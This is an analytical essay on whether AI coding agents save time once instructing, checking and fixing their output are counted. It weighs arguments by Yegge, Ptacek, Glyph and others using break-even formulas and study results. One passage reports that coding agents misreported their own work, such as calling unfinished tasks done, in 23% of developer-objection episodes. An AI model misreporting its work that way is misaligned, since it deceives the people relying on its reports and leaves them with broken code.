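# Is imperfect AI-written code worth it? The cost of fixing it against the cost of delegating

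## What is being compared: giving a coding task to a person or to a model

AI coding tools use large language models to write or change software for a programmer. The first widely used ones, in 2021 and 2022, completed the line the programmer was typing. Those of late 2026 can take a written instruction, run for hours and return a complete change, though it often contains mistakes. People's code is often wrong too, so mistakes alone don't settle whether the tools are worth using. An experienced engineer who gives work to a beginner expects to explain the task, answer questions, read the result and send parts of it back. The practical question is whether instructing a model, then checking and repairing its code, takes less time and money than getting the same work done another way.

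### One task, three routes

Suppose a company sells a web application where businesses keep their invoices, and customers want a button that exports those invoices as a spreadsheet. An experienced engineer on the team knows roughly where the button belongs. She can build it herself or assign the work to a junior colleague or a coding agent, which is an AI system that takes a written instruction, reads the codebase, edits files, runs commands and tests, and revises its work.

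The change takes the same path to customers whether a person or a model builds the button. Someone decides what the change should do, which is the instruction. Someone then writes the code and usually some tests, which are small programs that run the new code on known inputs and check whether the output is right. The author saves the work in steps called commits and bundles them into a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review. A reviewer approves the pull request or sends it back with comments. After approval, someone merges it into the main codebase, the shared copy from which the company builds its product. The company then releases the new version to customers, anywhere from minutes to weeks later.

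If the engineer does the job herself, she hardly needs instructions. As she works, she notices that one customer has 200,000 invoices, that clerks must not export invoices they have no permission to see, and that German spreadsheets use a decimal comma where American ones use a point. She decides how to handle each of these without having to explain it to anyone. She spends her time writing the code and the tests, and a colleague spends some time reviewing them.

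With a junior, the engineer has to explain those decisions, either in a written brief or by talking the task through. The junior then spends the most time on the task, reading unfamiliar parts of the codebase and writing the new part, and interrupts the engineer's other work with questions. When the pull request arrives, the engineer reads it, finds that the permission check is missing, explains why that matters, and reads it again after the correction. Her part of the work is the delegation overhead, meaning the time an experienced engineer spends turning an intention into instructions, answering questions, reviewing and correcting when someone else does the task. The company also pays for the junior's hours.

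With an agent, the engineer types an instruction and the agent searches the codebase, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. The company pays for computing instead of for someone's time writing the code. The engineer then has to find out whether the code is acceptable (the checking cost) and, if it isn't, make it acceptable (the fix cost), by editing it or by sending the agent another instruction. If she forgot to mention permissions, for example, the agent may ask about them, copy the rule from neighbouring code, or leave out the permission check. Unless it asks, she has to look at the result to find out what it did. If the company wants a second person's approval, a colleague's review time still counts as a cost, as it does when a person writes the code.

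So the agent writes the code, but a person still spends time instructing it, waiting for it, and checking and fixing its work. The break-even condition is that these together cost less than the alternative. Waiting is included because an engineer saves time only by doing other work while the agent runs.

"Junior" and "senior" here refer mainly to how much of a task is decided before a person receives it, and less to age. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the AI company uses its own model, Claude, illustrates the difference. An employee early in her career gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, she gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and designs the approach herself. The most senior people decide which problems the team should work on. Anthropic reports that Claude can now take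 on underspecified problems and work out a method, but that large gaps remain in choosing goals. Researchers mostly have to use cruder measures of seniority. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the employees of a software company by job title, from individual contributor through senior, staff and principal to management. Job titles are easy to look up but only roughly indicate how much of their own work people specify.

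### The tools and their dates

The meaning of "a model" in this comparison has changed so much since 2021 that a result is hard to use without knowing its date. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) classifies the tools by who carries out the work, regardless of how good the underlying model is.

Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot, which suggests lines or whole functions for the programmer to accept or reject. It appeared as a preview in June 2021 and went on general release by June 2022. ChatGPT added conversation in November 2022, so an engineer could paste in an error message, get an explanation and copy the suggested code back into her editor. Quispe and Xu put both tools in one generation, since the developer still had to read, adapt, place and run everything herself. None of the assistants available in mid-2023 could open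 a second file or run a test unprompted. The engineer adding the export button could hardly have handed the task to a model at that point, and would have done it herself with an assistant's help.

Delegating coding tasks to a model was still far from practical in late 2023. The best model then solved 1.96% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test that gives a model a real codebase and a real problem report and asks for a working change. The first widely used agents, Devin and SWE-agent, arrived around March 2024, and by May 2025 Claude Opus 4 was solving more than 70% of a human-vetted set of such tasks. Agents reached the mass market over the same period. The code editors Cursor and Windsurf added agent modes in November 2024, Copilot followed in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code went from preview in February to general release in May. Quispe and Xu date OpenAI's Codex to May 2025, while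 *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by OpenAI's own researchers Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, dates it to April.

Agents can also finish longer jobs than they used to. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Anthropic cites estimates of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. A model that fails half of its 12-hour jobs may still be worth using, but only if the person delegating can easily tell which ones failed.

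By 2026 agents were writing most of the code at some leading laboratories. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an October article on the company's stock-market filing, puts the figure at 90%. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, with engineers approving it, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). The shift extends well beyond the laboratories. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting software projects, agents wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, some 110 million that month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September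 GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) and Constantin's *GitHub Universe* (2026).

Each of these percentages depends on what is counted. Anthropic's 80% covers lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude, while its leadership's public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and concluded that it held for a minority of teams and that the company average was more like 50%. GitHub's number refers to first drafts, so it doesn't show how much a person rewrote before merging. None of these shares measures savings, because an engineer can spend all afternoon repairing an agent's code and still merge a change that is 90% machine-written.

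### Why studies disagree before anyone errs

Two careful studies of the same tool in the same year can reach opposite conclusions because they measure at different points between instruction and release. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) measure coding separately from finished output. They measure coding by lines, commits and pull requests, and finished output by resolved issues. Issues are work items in a firm's planning software, and a team resolves one only once the code is live. A tool could therefore raise every measure of coding without changing the number of resolved issues.

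| Measure | What it counts | What can go wrong with the export button |
|---|---|---|
| Task time | Hours from start to finish of one job | The clock may stop when the code first runs, or only after review and repair |
| Lines of code | Lines added or merged | 400 clumsy lines score higher than 90 good ones |
| Commits | Saved steps of work | Some authors save every few minutes, others once a day |
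| Pull requests | Bundles submitted or merged | Cutting the job into three bundles triples the count |
| Releases or resolved issues | Changes that reached users | A trivial button counts as much as a hard one |
| Self-reported value | What developers believe they gained | Nobody saw how long the job would have taken without AI |

Choosing a measure can also change what it measures. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. This gave engineers a reason to make more pull requests, so the researchers also had to check whether people were merely splitting their work into smaller pieces. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

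The fullest attempt to sort out the measures is *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a systematic review, which is a study that collects existing research by fixed rules. The review covers 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants and lists 187 different "markers" that researchers used for productivity or something close to it. The median paper used six. Researchers measured even task time in different ways. Some timed the work and reported seconds, hours or percentage changes, others asked developers to rate their speed on a scale, and others drew it from interviews. Wittig and colleagues concluded that one can usually compare such results only by direction, faster or slower, not by size.

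They also found that results varied with the kind of measurement. Among the papers that set out to study productivity, 71% of results based on developers' perceptions were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% for objective measures. Part of the gap may come from the questionnaires. A developer who disagrees that the tool improved her productivity might mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down, but she gives the same answer in both cases. The comparison is exploratory, since several results often came from one paper and the reviewers coded only their direction. Still, it is a good reason to treat perceptions and objective measures as different kinds of evidence. Developers can apparently find a tool useful even when it is unreliable, since results on outcomes such as speed were mostly positive, while five of the eight results on the quality of the tools themselves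 were negative, mostly complaints about incorrect output.

Studies also differ in how they separate the tool's effect from other influences. In a randomized trial, chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. If a coin toss assigns the export button to the AI group and a similar job to the other group, then over many tosses the two groups should have about equally hard jobs and equally good engineers. A lasting difference between the groups would then suggest that the tool caused it. But trials tend to be small and short, and the tool may be a generation old by the time the results appear.

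Companies rarely assign AI tools at random, so much of the evidence from real firms comes from staggered difference-in-differences studies, in which people or firms took up the tool at different times. Suppose an engineer submitted 10 pull requests a month before she adopted an agent and 14 afterwards, while colleagues whose AI use did not change went from 10 to 11 over the same months. Her output rose by four and theirs by one, so the estimated effect is the difference, three pull requests a month. This estimate depends on the assumption that without the agent she would have followed the same trend as her colleagues.

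That assumption is weakest where people decide for themselves whether to adopt. In He and colleagues' data, early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests than other developers before they adopted, so the researchers compare each developer with her own past. This doesn't rule out other changes that coincide with adoption. Quispe and Xu describe a developer who installs an agent because she has decided to write an application in an unfamiliar programming language. Her output changes in the month she adopts, but the project explains some of the change. Chen and Stratton study adoption by whole firms, where the date depends partly on how long security and legal approvals take. These dates are less tied to any one engineer's plans, but using them dilutes the estimate because many engineers at an adopting firm may not use the tool.

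Any study design gives an estimate, and a confidence interval gives the range of true effects that the data do not rule out. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which means that if they repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Chen and Stratton, for example, found no significant effect of AI agents on firms' total employment or on the number of engineers. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment, but for engineers they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so a loss of one engineer in ten could have gone undetected. The interval accounts only for chance. If the engineers who adopted an agent were about to speed up anyway, a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

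## The case that code need only be cheap to fix

People who defend AI-written code rarely deny that it contains mistakes. They argue that a mistake should be judged by how long it takes to find and fix, and that programmers have always spent that time on one another's code. Steve Yegge made this argument in 2023, when a model could do little more than suggest code in a chat window. Thomas Ptacek made it again in 2025, after coding agents had reached the mass market. The argument depends on a short calculation that neither wrote out.

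### All code needs checking

Yegge's *Cheating is All You Need* (March 2023) replies to programmers who said they couldn't trust a language model's code because it might have bugs. He answers that they can't trust code copied from a website either, or code from elsewhere in their own codebase, or code they have just written carefully by hand. In his view, software engineering exists as a discipline because nobody can trust code, which is why companies have reviewers, tests, security scanners and staging environments (private copies of a system for trying out changes). Everyone's code has to go through these checks, he argues, so needing to check a model's code is no objection to using it. Birchtree's short blog post *Mostly Correct is Still Useful* agrees, and adds that a big company would be reckless to release code without checks, whether a model or a person wrote it.

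This is a good answer to anyone who rejects the tools because they make mistakes, but it doesn't show how much checking each kind of code needs. If a model's change takes four times as long to check as a colleague's, the model may still not be worth using, even though both changes need checking.

Yegge's point implies that a fair comparison must include the cost of checking the human's work too. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's comparison of its own and other models with experienced professionals in 44 occupations, count the time an expert spends reviewing a model's work. They acknowledge that they leave out the time someone would spend reviewing the professional's work, which makes the human's work look cheaper than it is.

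Yegge also argues that if the model's draft is 80% correct and the programmer fixes the last 20% by hand, she does a fifth of the work and so is five times as productive. But he leaves out the time she spends writing the request and finding which 20% is wrong, and he assumes that the last fifth of the code takes a fifth of the time. For the export button, the missing part might be the permission check, which takes only a few lines of code but most of the thought.

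Yegge had a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Full Circle of Developer Productivity with Steve Yegge*, he had joined Sourcegraph as head of engineering in October 2022. The company sold code search tools and was launching a coding assistant called Cody. His essay ends with a tour of Cody and an invitation to apply for jobs, and he warns readers about both at the start. His commercial interest is a reason to discount the fivefold gain, which he didn't measure, but it doesn't affect his point about trust, which readers can judge for themselves. Even among his colleagues, about two-thirds of those who answered an internal poll felt indifferent or negative about using language models for coding.

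### From an intern's wage to a supervisor's time

Ptacek's *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts* appeared in June 2025 on the blog of his employer, Fly.io, which rents out servers. The essay doesn't promote a Fly.io product, though the company presumably gains when people write more software. Ptacek defends agents, and he tells readers who paste code from a chat window that they aren't doing what he does. If an agent calls a function that doesn't exist, the code fails to compile. The agent reads the error and tries again, so the engineer never has to see or fix the mistake.

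Ptacek answers the complaint that agents write code like a junior developer's by asking whether an intern costs $20 a month, then the price of the AI code editor Cursor. He answers the complaint that engineers won't know what is in the code by saying that they were always responsible for what they merged and should read it. He says he reads the model's code line by line, merges almost nothing without edits, and expects to spend five to ten minutes putting a change into his own style. He also imagines a developer who sets agents to work on 13 jobs in the morning and comes back to 13 pull requests. He means the example to recommend the tools, but eight of the 13 aren't good enough at first: she throws three away and prompts again, and gives five the feedback she would give a junior. She merges the other five.

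The comparison with an intern's pay is weaker than it looks, because an intern also takes up an experienced engineer's time and the $20 replaces only the wages. Ptacek mostly takes for granted how much supervision an agent needs compared with an intern. He says that making less able coders productive is part of a senior developer's job, whether those coders are people or programs.

Yegge had come closer to that question in 2024. BMann Consulting's *The Death of the Junior Developer* quotes his essay of the same name on a law firm that increasingly needs only its senior associates. The senior associates describe the tasks, the model does what junior associates used to do, and the seniors review the results. The seniors therefore still do the briefing and reviewing, which are the main parts of delegation overhead. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, called Yegge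 "hardly an unbiased source" because Yegge worked on Cody, but said the anecdotes matched what he had seen himself.

Yegge applied the idea to software in *The death of the stubborn developer*, which Sourcegraph published in December 2024. He writes that every project contains fairly self-contained tasks, such as updating a set of tests, and that teams often give these to juniors because their scope is small. He thought models could already do most of them, leaving people to do the planning and coordination. In *Revenge of the junior developer*, from March 2025, he suggests counting one agent as roughly one extra junior developer, provided someone keeps it busy for eight to ten hours a day. He considered $10 to $12 an hour a bargain for an engineer who "just needs a good babysitter". The argument depends on how much time a developer spends supervising the agent, which Yegge doesn't estimate,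 beyond supposing that a developer can supervise two agents and still get other work done.

The best explanation of why an agent might need less of that time comes from *15+ years of working with coding agents*, by the founder of RavenDB, a database product. As the company grew to between five and ten developers, the founder stopped writing most of the code and started handing out features, which often needed a review round or two. The founder points out that nobody expects perfect output from human developers, and that juniors are worth having even though their work goes through several rounds. An agent's work also goes through several rounds, but they are much shorter. A developer's code arrives days after the conversation about it, while an agent's arrives in the time it takes to fetch a coffee, when the engineer still remembers what she asked for and why. She can then notice that the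 work has drifted from the plan before anyone builds on it. This is a plausible reason for lower overhead, though the founder gives no timings.

### The break-even condition

All of these claims fit into one comparison, measured in minutes of the experienced engineer's time. Let H be the time she needs to do the task herself, including her own testing and corrections. If she gives it to a model instead, she spends W minutes writing instructions, I minutes waiting with nothing else to do, C minutes checking the result and F minutes fixing it. The model saves her time if

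W + I + C + F < H

Other writers propose much the same test. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) applies it to spreadsheets: prompting, evaluating and reworking a draft must together take less time than building the spreadsheet from scratch. Lijo (2026) uses the same four terms in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time AI saves. In *Management as AI superpower*, on One Useful Thing, the business professor Ethan Mollick compares the time a task would take you with the time needed to request, wait for and evaluate a model's attempt, which you may have to do more than once. In his example, a task would take you an hour and the model's result takes half an hour to check, so delegating is worthwhile only if the model is very likely to succeed. Mollick assumes you will replace a bad draft, either with another attempt or with your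 own work. Yegge and Ptacek focus on drafts that are wrong but quick to repair, which is why F needs its own term.

Suppose the engineer could build a date filter for the invoice list in 45 minutes. If she delegates it to the model, she spends five minutes writing the instruction, one minute waiting, and five minutes checking the code. That adds up to 11 minutes, so delegating saves time if fixing the code takes less than 45 − 11 = 34 minutes.

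Delegating would save her time even if the code were never right the first time. If every draft of every such task needed 20 minutes of repair, she would spend 31 minutes on each task instead of 45, almost a third less.

Even if the draft is perfect, she spends 11 minutes instructing, waiting and checking, so she can work at most 45/11, or about 4.1, times as fast. Lijo gives the general rule that the speedup can't exceed H divided by the time spent on those three steps, however good the model is. Yegge's fivefold gain is therefore out of reach on this task. If his 80% rule holds and she fixes the last fifth in a fifth of the usual time, F is nine minutes and the total is 20. She then works 2.25 times as fast, which is still a large gain.

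Over many tasks, F is an average, so a few very long repairs can raise it sharply. Suppose nine drafts need ten minutes of fixing each and the tenth has a fault that takes 250 minutes to repair. The average is then 34 minutes, which eliminates the whole saving. The engineer can limit the loss by throwing away a hopeless draft and writing the code from scratch. She then loses only the 11 minutes she has already spent, and the average F over the ten tasks falls to 13.5 minutes. But this works only if she can recognise a hopeless draft before she has spent an afternoon on it.

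The GDPval figures show how much depends on F, the fix cost, which Lijo calls "the assumption doing the work". Professionals took 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes to produce an attempt, an expert took 109 minutes to review one, and graders preferred the model's version to the professional's 39% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert redoes the task from scratch whenever the model's version loses, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast when trying GPT-5 first. Lijo keeps the other numbers but supposes that every failed draft takes no time to fix, which raises the figure to 3.56. The true value for this way of working lies between the two.

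Assuming a full redo is probably too pessimistic. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing attempts, they most often called the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and only about 29% of ratings called it bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and GDPval covers far more than programming, so the numbers don't carry over to a coding agent of late 2026. The formula also leaves out W, because the researchers had already written the instructions. Still, the same model with the same review time can be barely worth using or very helpful, depending on how much work it takes to repair a bad draft.

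The comparison is fair only if both routes produce work of the same standard. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six, leaving the two errors for someone else to find. An engineer can likewise make C and F as small as she likes by not looking for errors. Anyone who sets C to zero needs a reason to think the code is good enough unread. Yegge argued in 2023 that no code is, though he seems to have moved some distance from that premise, judging by the headline of a 2026 interview, O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*.

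### Beating a junior and beating her own time

When the alternative is a junior, the relevant quantity is the delegation overhead, D. The model takes less of her time than the junior does if

W + I + C + F < D

Suppose, for illustration, that for the date filter she would spend eight minutes on the brief, seven on questions and 15 on reviewing and corrections, so that D is 30. Using the model now takes her less time than delegating only if fixing takes less than 30 − 11 = 19 minutes.

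| Fixing time (F) | Total with the model | Against doing it herself (H = 45) | Against a junior (D = 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 11 min | Saves 34 min | Saves 19 min |
| 10 min | 21 min | Saves 24 min | Saves 9 min |
| 20 min | 31 min | Saves 14 min | Loses 1 min |
| 40 min | 51 min | Loses 6 min | Loses 21 min |

In this example, with 20 minutes of fixing, the model is a good substitute for the engineer's own work but a slightly worse choice than the junior. That may seem odd, since people often praise agents by comparing them with juniors, but the junior comes out ahead because D leaves out the junior's own hours. The founder of RavenDB found it hard to watch developers take several days over what felt like a two-hour job. But the founder didn't have to spend those days on it, and the team delivered far more features than one person could have.

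If the engineer delegates only to save her own time, she gives a task to a junior only when D is less than H. For those tasks, a model that beats the junior also beats her own work, because a total below D is also below H. But a model can beat her own work without beating the junior, as the row with 20 minutes of fixing shows.

She may also delegate so that the junior learns. A newcomer might need 70 minutes of her time on the 45-minute filter, which she might gladly give because the next filter will go faster. D is now greater than H, and the model takes less of her time than the junior whenever fixing takes less than 59 minutes. If fixing takes 40 minutes, the model takes 51 minutes of her time in total. That is 19 fewer than the junior would need, but six more than doing the job herself, so using the model would still waste her time. The junior would also go untaught, and neither test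 includes that loss.

A comparison with a junior therefore means little until someone says which junior and which task. If only the engineer's time matters, she should pick the option with the smallest of the three totals, and a team without juniors can ignore D.

Ptacek writes about the projects a programmer puts off for a year or a whole career because getting started is so tedious. If nobody was going to do the work, giving it to a model doesn't save the engineer H or D, and she has to ask whether the result is worth 11 minutes plus repairs.

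### Wages, fees and the junior's hours

Minutes of the engineer's time leave out two costs that the company pays, the model's fee and the junior's wages. To include them, let s be the cost of a minute of the engineer's time, j the cost of a minute of the junior's, J the number of minutes the junior works on the task, and k the tool's fee for it. The three routes then cost:

- Engineer alone: sH
- Junior: sD + jJ
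- Model: s(W + I + C + F) + k

Suppose the engineer costs $2 a minute, the junior costs $1 a minute and needs three hours, and the tool costs $2. At the rate Yegge quoted in 2025, $2 buys 10 to 12 minutes of an agent's running time. The filter then costs $90 if the engineer builds it herself, $64 if she delegates it to the model, including 20 minutes of fixing, and $240 if she delegates it to the junior, including $180 for the junior's pay.

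Counting money instead of time makes little difference when the alternative is the engineer doing the work herself. The longest fixing time at which the model is still the better choice drops from 34 minutes to 33, because the model's fee equals one minute of her pay. Patwardhan and colleagues got similarly close results for GPT-5 when they priced everyone's time at median wages: trying the model first was 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone and 1.18 times as cheap. The difference is much larger when the alternative is a junior. The model can then need up to 108 minutes of fixing, instead of 19, before it becomes the worse choice. This is the sound part of Ptacek's remark about interns. An agent can need more supervision than a junior and still cost less overall, because the company doesn't pay anyone to write the code.

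The example also makes employing a junior at all look foolish. The company pays $180 in wages to free 15 minutes of the engineer's time, which is worth it only if her time is worth more than $12 a minute, six times what it costs. That can happen when she is the only person who can do something urgent. More often, a company that gives such a task to a junior is probably paying for something besides the finished filter, such as the junior's training.

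Whether to count the junior's $180 in wages depends on what she would otherwise do. If she is on the payroll anyway and has nothing else to work on, giving her task to a model saves none of that money. Giving her the task then costs only the $60 of the engineer's time, and the model is cheaper only if fixing its code takes less than 18 minutes. If she has other work worth at least her wage, the full $180 counts and the limit goes back up to 108 minutes or more. The same question applies on a smaller scale to the tool's fee, since one more task adds nothing to a flat monthly subscription but does add to a bill based on use. Lijo avoids the problem by reporting minutes and money in separate columns, because the exchange rate between them depends on who is paying and what for.

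## The case that checking and repair use up the saving

In the date filter example, delegating saved time because checking the model's code took five minutes and fixing it took less than 34. Sceptics usually accept this kind of arithmetic but dispute the numbers. They argue that checking and fixing take much longer than users think, and that people who use the tools every day estimate that time poorly.

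### The futzing fraction

The programmer Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, turned the sceptical case into a formula. To futz is to fiddle with something without getting far, and the fraction compares the time an engineer spends fiddling with a model to the time the task would take her by hand:

FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

W, I and C are again the minutes for writing, waiting and checking, but now for a single attempt. H is the time the task takes by hand. E is the tool's price, converted into the amount of her time the same money would buy. P is the probability that an attempt is good enough for her to stop prompting. Delegating saves time if the fraction is below 1.

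Glyph divides by P because he assumes that she keeps prompting until the code is right. If each attempt has a one in three chance of success, she needs three attempts on average, and she has to write, wait and check each time. Glyph treats P as an average, so a model that usually produces the right code on the fourth prompt has a P of 1/4, even if it almost never succeeds on the first. P equals the first-try success rate (the share of tasks on which she accepts the delivered code without changes) only if later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first.

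Glyph's worked example uses the same times as the date filter, plus a fee worth about a second of the engineer's time. He meant these numbers to be absurdly generous to the model. Each attempt takes 11 minutes, so the fraction is 0.49 for two attempts, 0.73 for three and 0.98 for four. For five it is 1.22, because she spends 55 minutes on a 45-minute job.

An enthusiast might put P at 5/13, or about 0.38, judging by Ptacek's imagined batch of 13 pull requests, of which the developer merges five as they are. At 11 minutes an attempt, Glyph's fraction is then 0.64, a comfortable saving. If the developer needed 12 minutes instead of five to check each attempt, the fraction would rise to 1.04 and there would be no saving.

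### Retrying or repairing

In *The Futzing Fraction*, Glyph assumes the model's work is either right and saves time or wrong and wastes time. The formula leaves out drafts that are nearly right and need editing. An earlier formula for customer service, in *The economic trade-offs of large language models* (2023), included them, since a support worker could use a suggested reply, edit it or ignore it. Editing matters at least as much in programming. Ptacek says he edits nearly everything he merges.

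Suppose the engineer asks for one draft and repairs it herself if it is wrong. She spends 11 minutes on every task and F minutes more on the share of tasks that fail, so her expected time is

11 + (1 − P)F

If a failed draft is useless and she has to start over, F equals H, which is 45 minutes. Delegating then saves time when 11 + (1 − P) × 45 is less than 45, or when P is greater than 11/45, about 0.24. Retrying until the code is right takes 11/P minutes on average, so it breaks even at the same success rate. Retrying saves more time than a single attempt when P is well above that rate and loses more when P is well below it.

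The GDPval results follow this pattern. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the speedup under both policies for four OpenAI models, taking P as the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work. Producing and reviewing an attempt took slightly more than a quarter of the time the expert needed to do the task, so the break-even point was about 28%. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of the time. An expert who tried it once, then did the task by hand if the attempt failed, would have worked 0.87 times as fast as without the model, and one who kept retrying would have worked 0.46 times as fast. With o4-mini, which won 29% of the time, both figures were just above 1. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, and retrying raised the speedup from 1.12 to 1.39. The researchers think their estimates for retrying are too low, because a professional would improve the prompt after each failure and learn to review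 faster.

The result changes if the engineer can repair a bad draft in less time than it takes to start over. The table gives the expected minutes for the 45-minute filter, assuming a repair takes 20 minutes.

| Success rate per attempt (P) | Retry until right | Try once, then start over | Try once, then repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never finishes | 56 | 31 |
| 1/5 | 55 | 47 | 27 |
| 1/4 | 44 | 44.8 | 26 |
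| 1/3 | 33 | 41 | 24.3 |
| 1/2 | 22 | 33.5 | 21 |

If the engineer repairs failed drafts, delegating takes less time than the 45 minutes needed to do the work by hand at every success rate in the table. In Glyph's losing case, where P is 1/5, the engineer saves 18 minutes by repairing the first draft instead of losing ten by retrying. Repairing is better than retrying until P reaches 0.55, when further attempts would take 20 minutes on average, the same as a repair.

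Developers fix agents' code both by telling the agent what to correct and by editing it themselves. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports on 13 experienced developers observed working with agents. Nine of them worked in areas they knew well and reviewed every change. Five of the nine told the agent what to correct, one of them to keep everything in the same conversation. The other four edited the code themselves, one of them to avoid having to explain it all again later. Another participant had once asked for an animated web banner about "30 times" without getting it, and a limit on retries would have helped.

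Some evidence from autocomplete looks more like Glyph's two outcomes. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (2026), an analysis of 53,600 edits, found that developers mostly kept a completion nearly unchanged or deleted it. But deleting a few suggested lines takes seconds, whereas an agent's change may run to hundreds of lines, so developers lose more by discarding it and have more reason to repair it.

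Glyph's formula therefore doesn't show that a model with a low success rate wastes time. The disagreement is about how large C and F are. If checking the date filter takes 20 minutes and repairing it takes 30, the engineer spends 56 minutes whenever the draft is wrong, and more than about 37% of drafts must be right for delegating to save time. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of a worker who can check an AI's output and redo it, shows that a slight change in the worker's ability or the AI's can abruptly change whether she does the work herself, delegates it and checks the result, or delegates it without checking. Two competent engineers can therefore disagree about whether the same tool is worth using and each be right about their own work.

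### Wins are easier to remember

Glyph expects people to guess C too low and P too high, and he compares prompting to playing a slot machine. A gambler remembers winning a thousand dollars but forgets each dollar lost along the way. Similarly, an engineer who loses ten minutes to a useless answer thinks little of it and tries again. When a prompt finally does four hours of work, she is delighted and may not notice that her ten-minute attempts have taken six hours.

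Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, adds another comparison with gambling. A modern slot machine can take 20 cents, pay back 15 and play a victory tune, so the player loses money but feels she has won. Thomas, who works at an AI company and uses the tools daily, thinks a screen filling up with code can have a similar effect. The developer sees a lot of output immediately but finds out weeks later whether it was any good. Thomas also cites METR's finding that developers using early-2025 tools felt faster but were slower.

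Ptacek quotes a friend who felt he was "sipping rocket fuel" while colleagues who didn't use AI stood still, and adds that the friend had no reason to lie. In *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI*, Ludicity, a blogger who runs a software consultancy, replies that people can also be wrong because they are excited. Ludicity's own acquaintances were less impressed. One advised anyone giving the tools a fair trial to "be ready to try repeatedly". Another's agent spent five hours failing to fix errors in some tests. A third needed to write only a couple of sentences to get a model to fix an application's biggest performance problem, but the model also made a terrible decision about error handling.

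Ludicity also objects to Ptacek's remark that anyone who tried a model six months earlier and failed wasn't doing what serious users do now. Ludicity asks why, if the tools didn't work six months ago, enthusiasts sounded just as sure of them then. This is a good reason to discount enthusiasm, but it doesn't show that the tools hadn't improved. ezyang (2025) wrote in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* that early in 2025, model-written code was too sloppy for the production code of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. By December, ezyang was regularly submitting and reviewing PyTorch changes written with substantial help from a model.

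Ludicity concedes that the tools look useful for a fair number of tedious problems, and that a model can sometimes spot in seconds the kind of mistake a programmer can lose five hours to. This is close to Ptacek's own account of reading and editing every change, and the two disagree mostly about the friend.

The enthusiasts' best answer on memory is that an agent can fail and try again without taking much of a person's time. If the owner of the five-hour agent was doing other work, the failure used mostly computing time. Striking failures are also memorable, so the bias needn't always favour the tool. An engineer can also limit the time she loses by deciding beforehand when to stop, as Glyph recommends. If she gives up on the date filter after two failed attempts, she loses at most 22 minutes.

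### Code that looks right

Reviewers read less closely when a colleague uses the right terms and describes the problem as a specialist would, because they assume that person probably knows the subject. Glyph points out that this shortcut doesn't work with a model, which has learned the vocabulary of every field and sounds like an expert whether or not it is right. He concludes that anyone who estimates C from experience with human colleagues will guess far too low.

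*On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (Newport, 2026) quotes two messages from a senior engineer in Silicon Valley. In January, he had just switched to Claude Code and guessed that a week's task now took him two days. Months later, he wrote that features he had built with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. He said the code had looked reasonable but contained "hard-to-spot bugs".

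Developers also can't safely skip checking by relying on the agent's own account of its work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found about 16,000 episodes in which a developer had visibly objected to something. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by calling a task done when it wasn't.

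Ptacek relies instead on reading every line and on the compiler and tests. This works well for invented function names but less well for the invoice export, where code without a permission check compiles and passes every test unless someone wrote one for permissions. He also says programmers overrate their own first drafts, which is probably true, but a reviewer can still use an experienced colleague's record to decide where to look hardest. A new junior has no such record, so losing these cues is a stronger argument against replacing a trusted colleague with a model than against replacing a beginner.

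### Understanding code that someone else wrote

To check code properly, an engineer has to work out what it does and why. If she writes it herself, she learns this along the way. Newport's engineer called it "famously hard" to understand code you didn't write, and said this makes it easy to skip the review, especially when everyone is trying to go ten times as fast.

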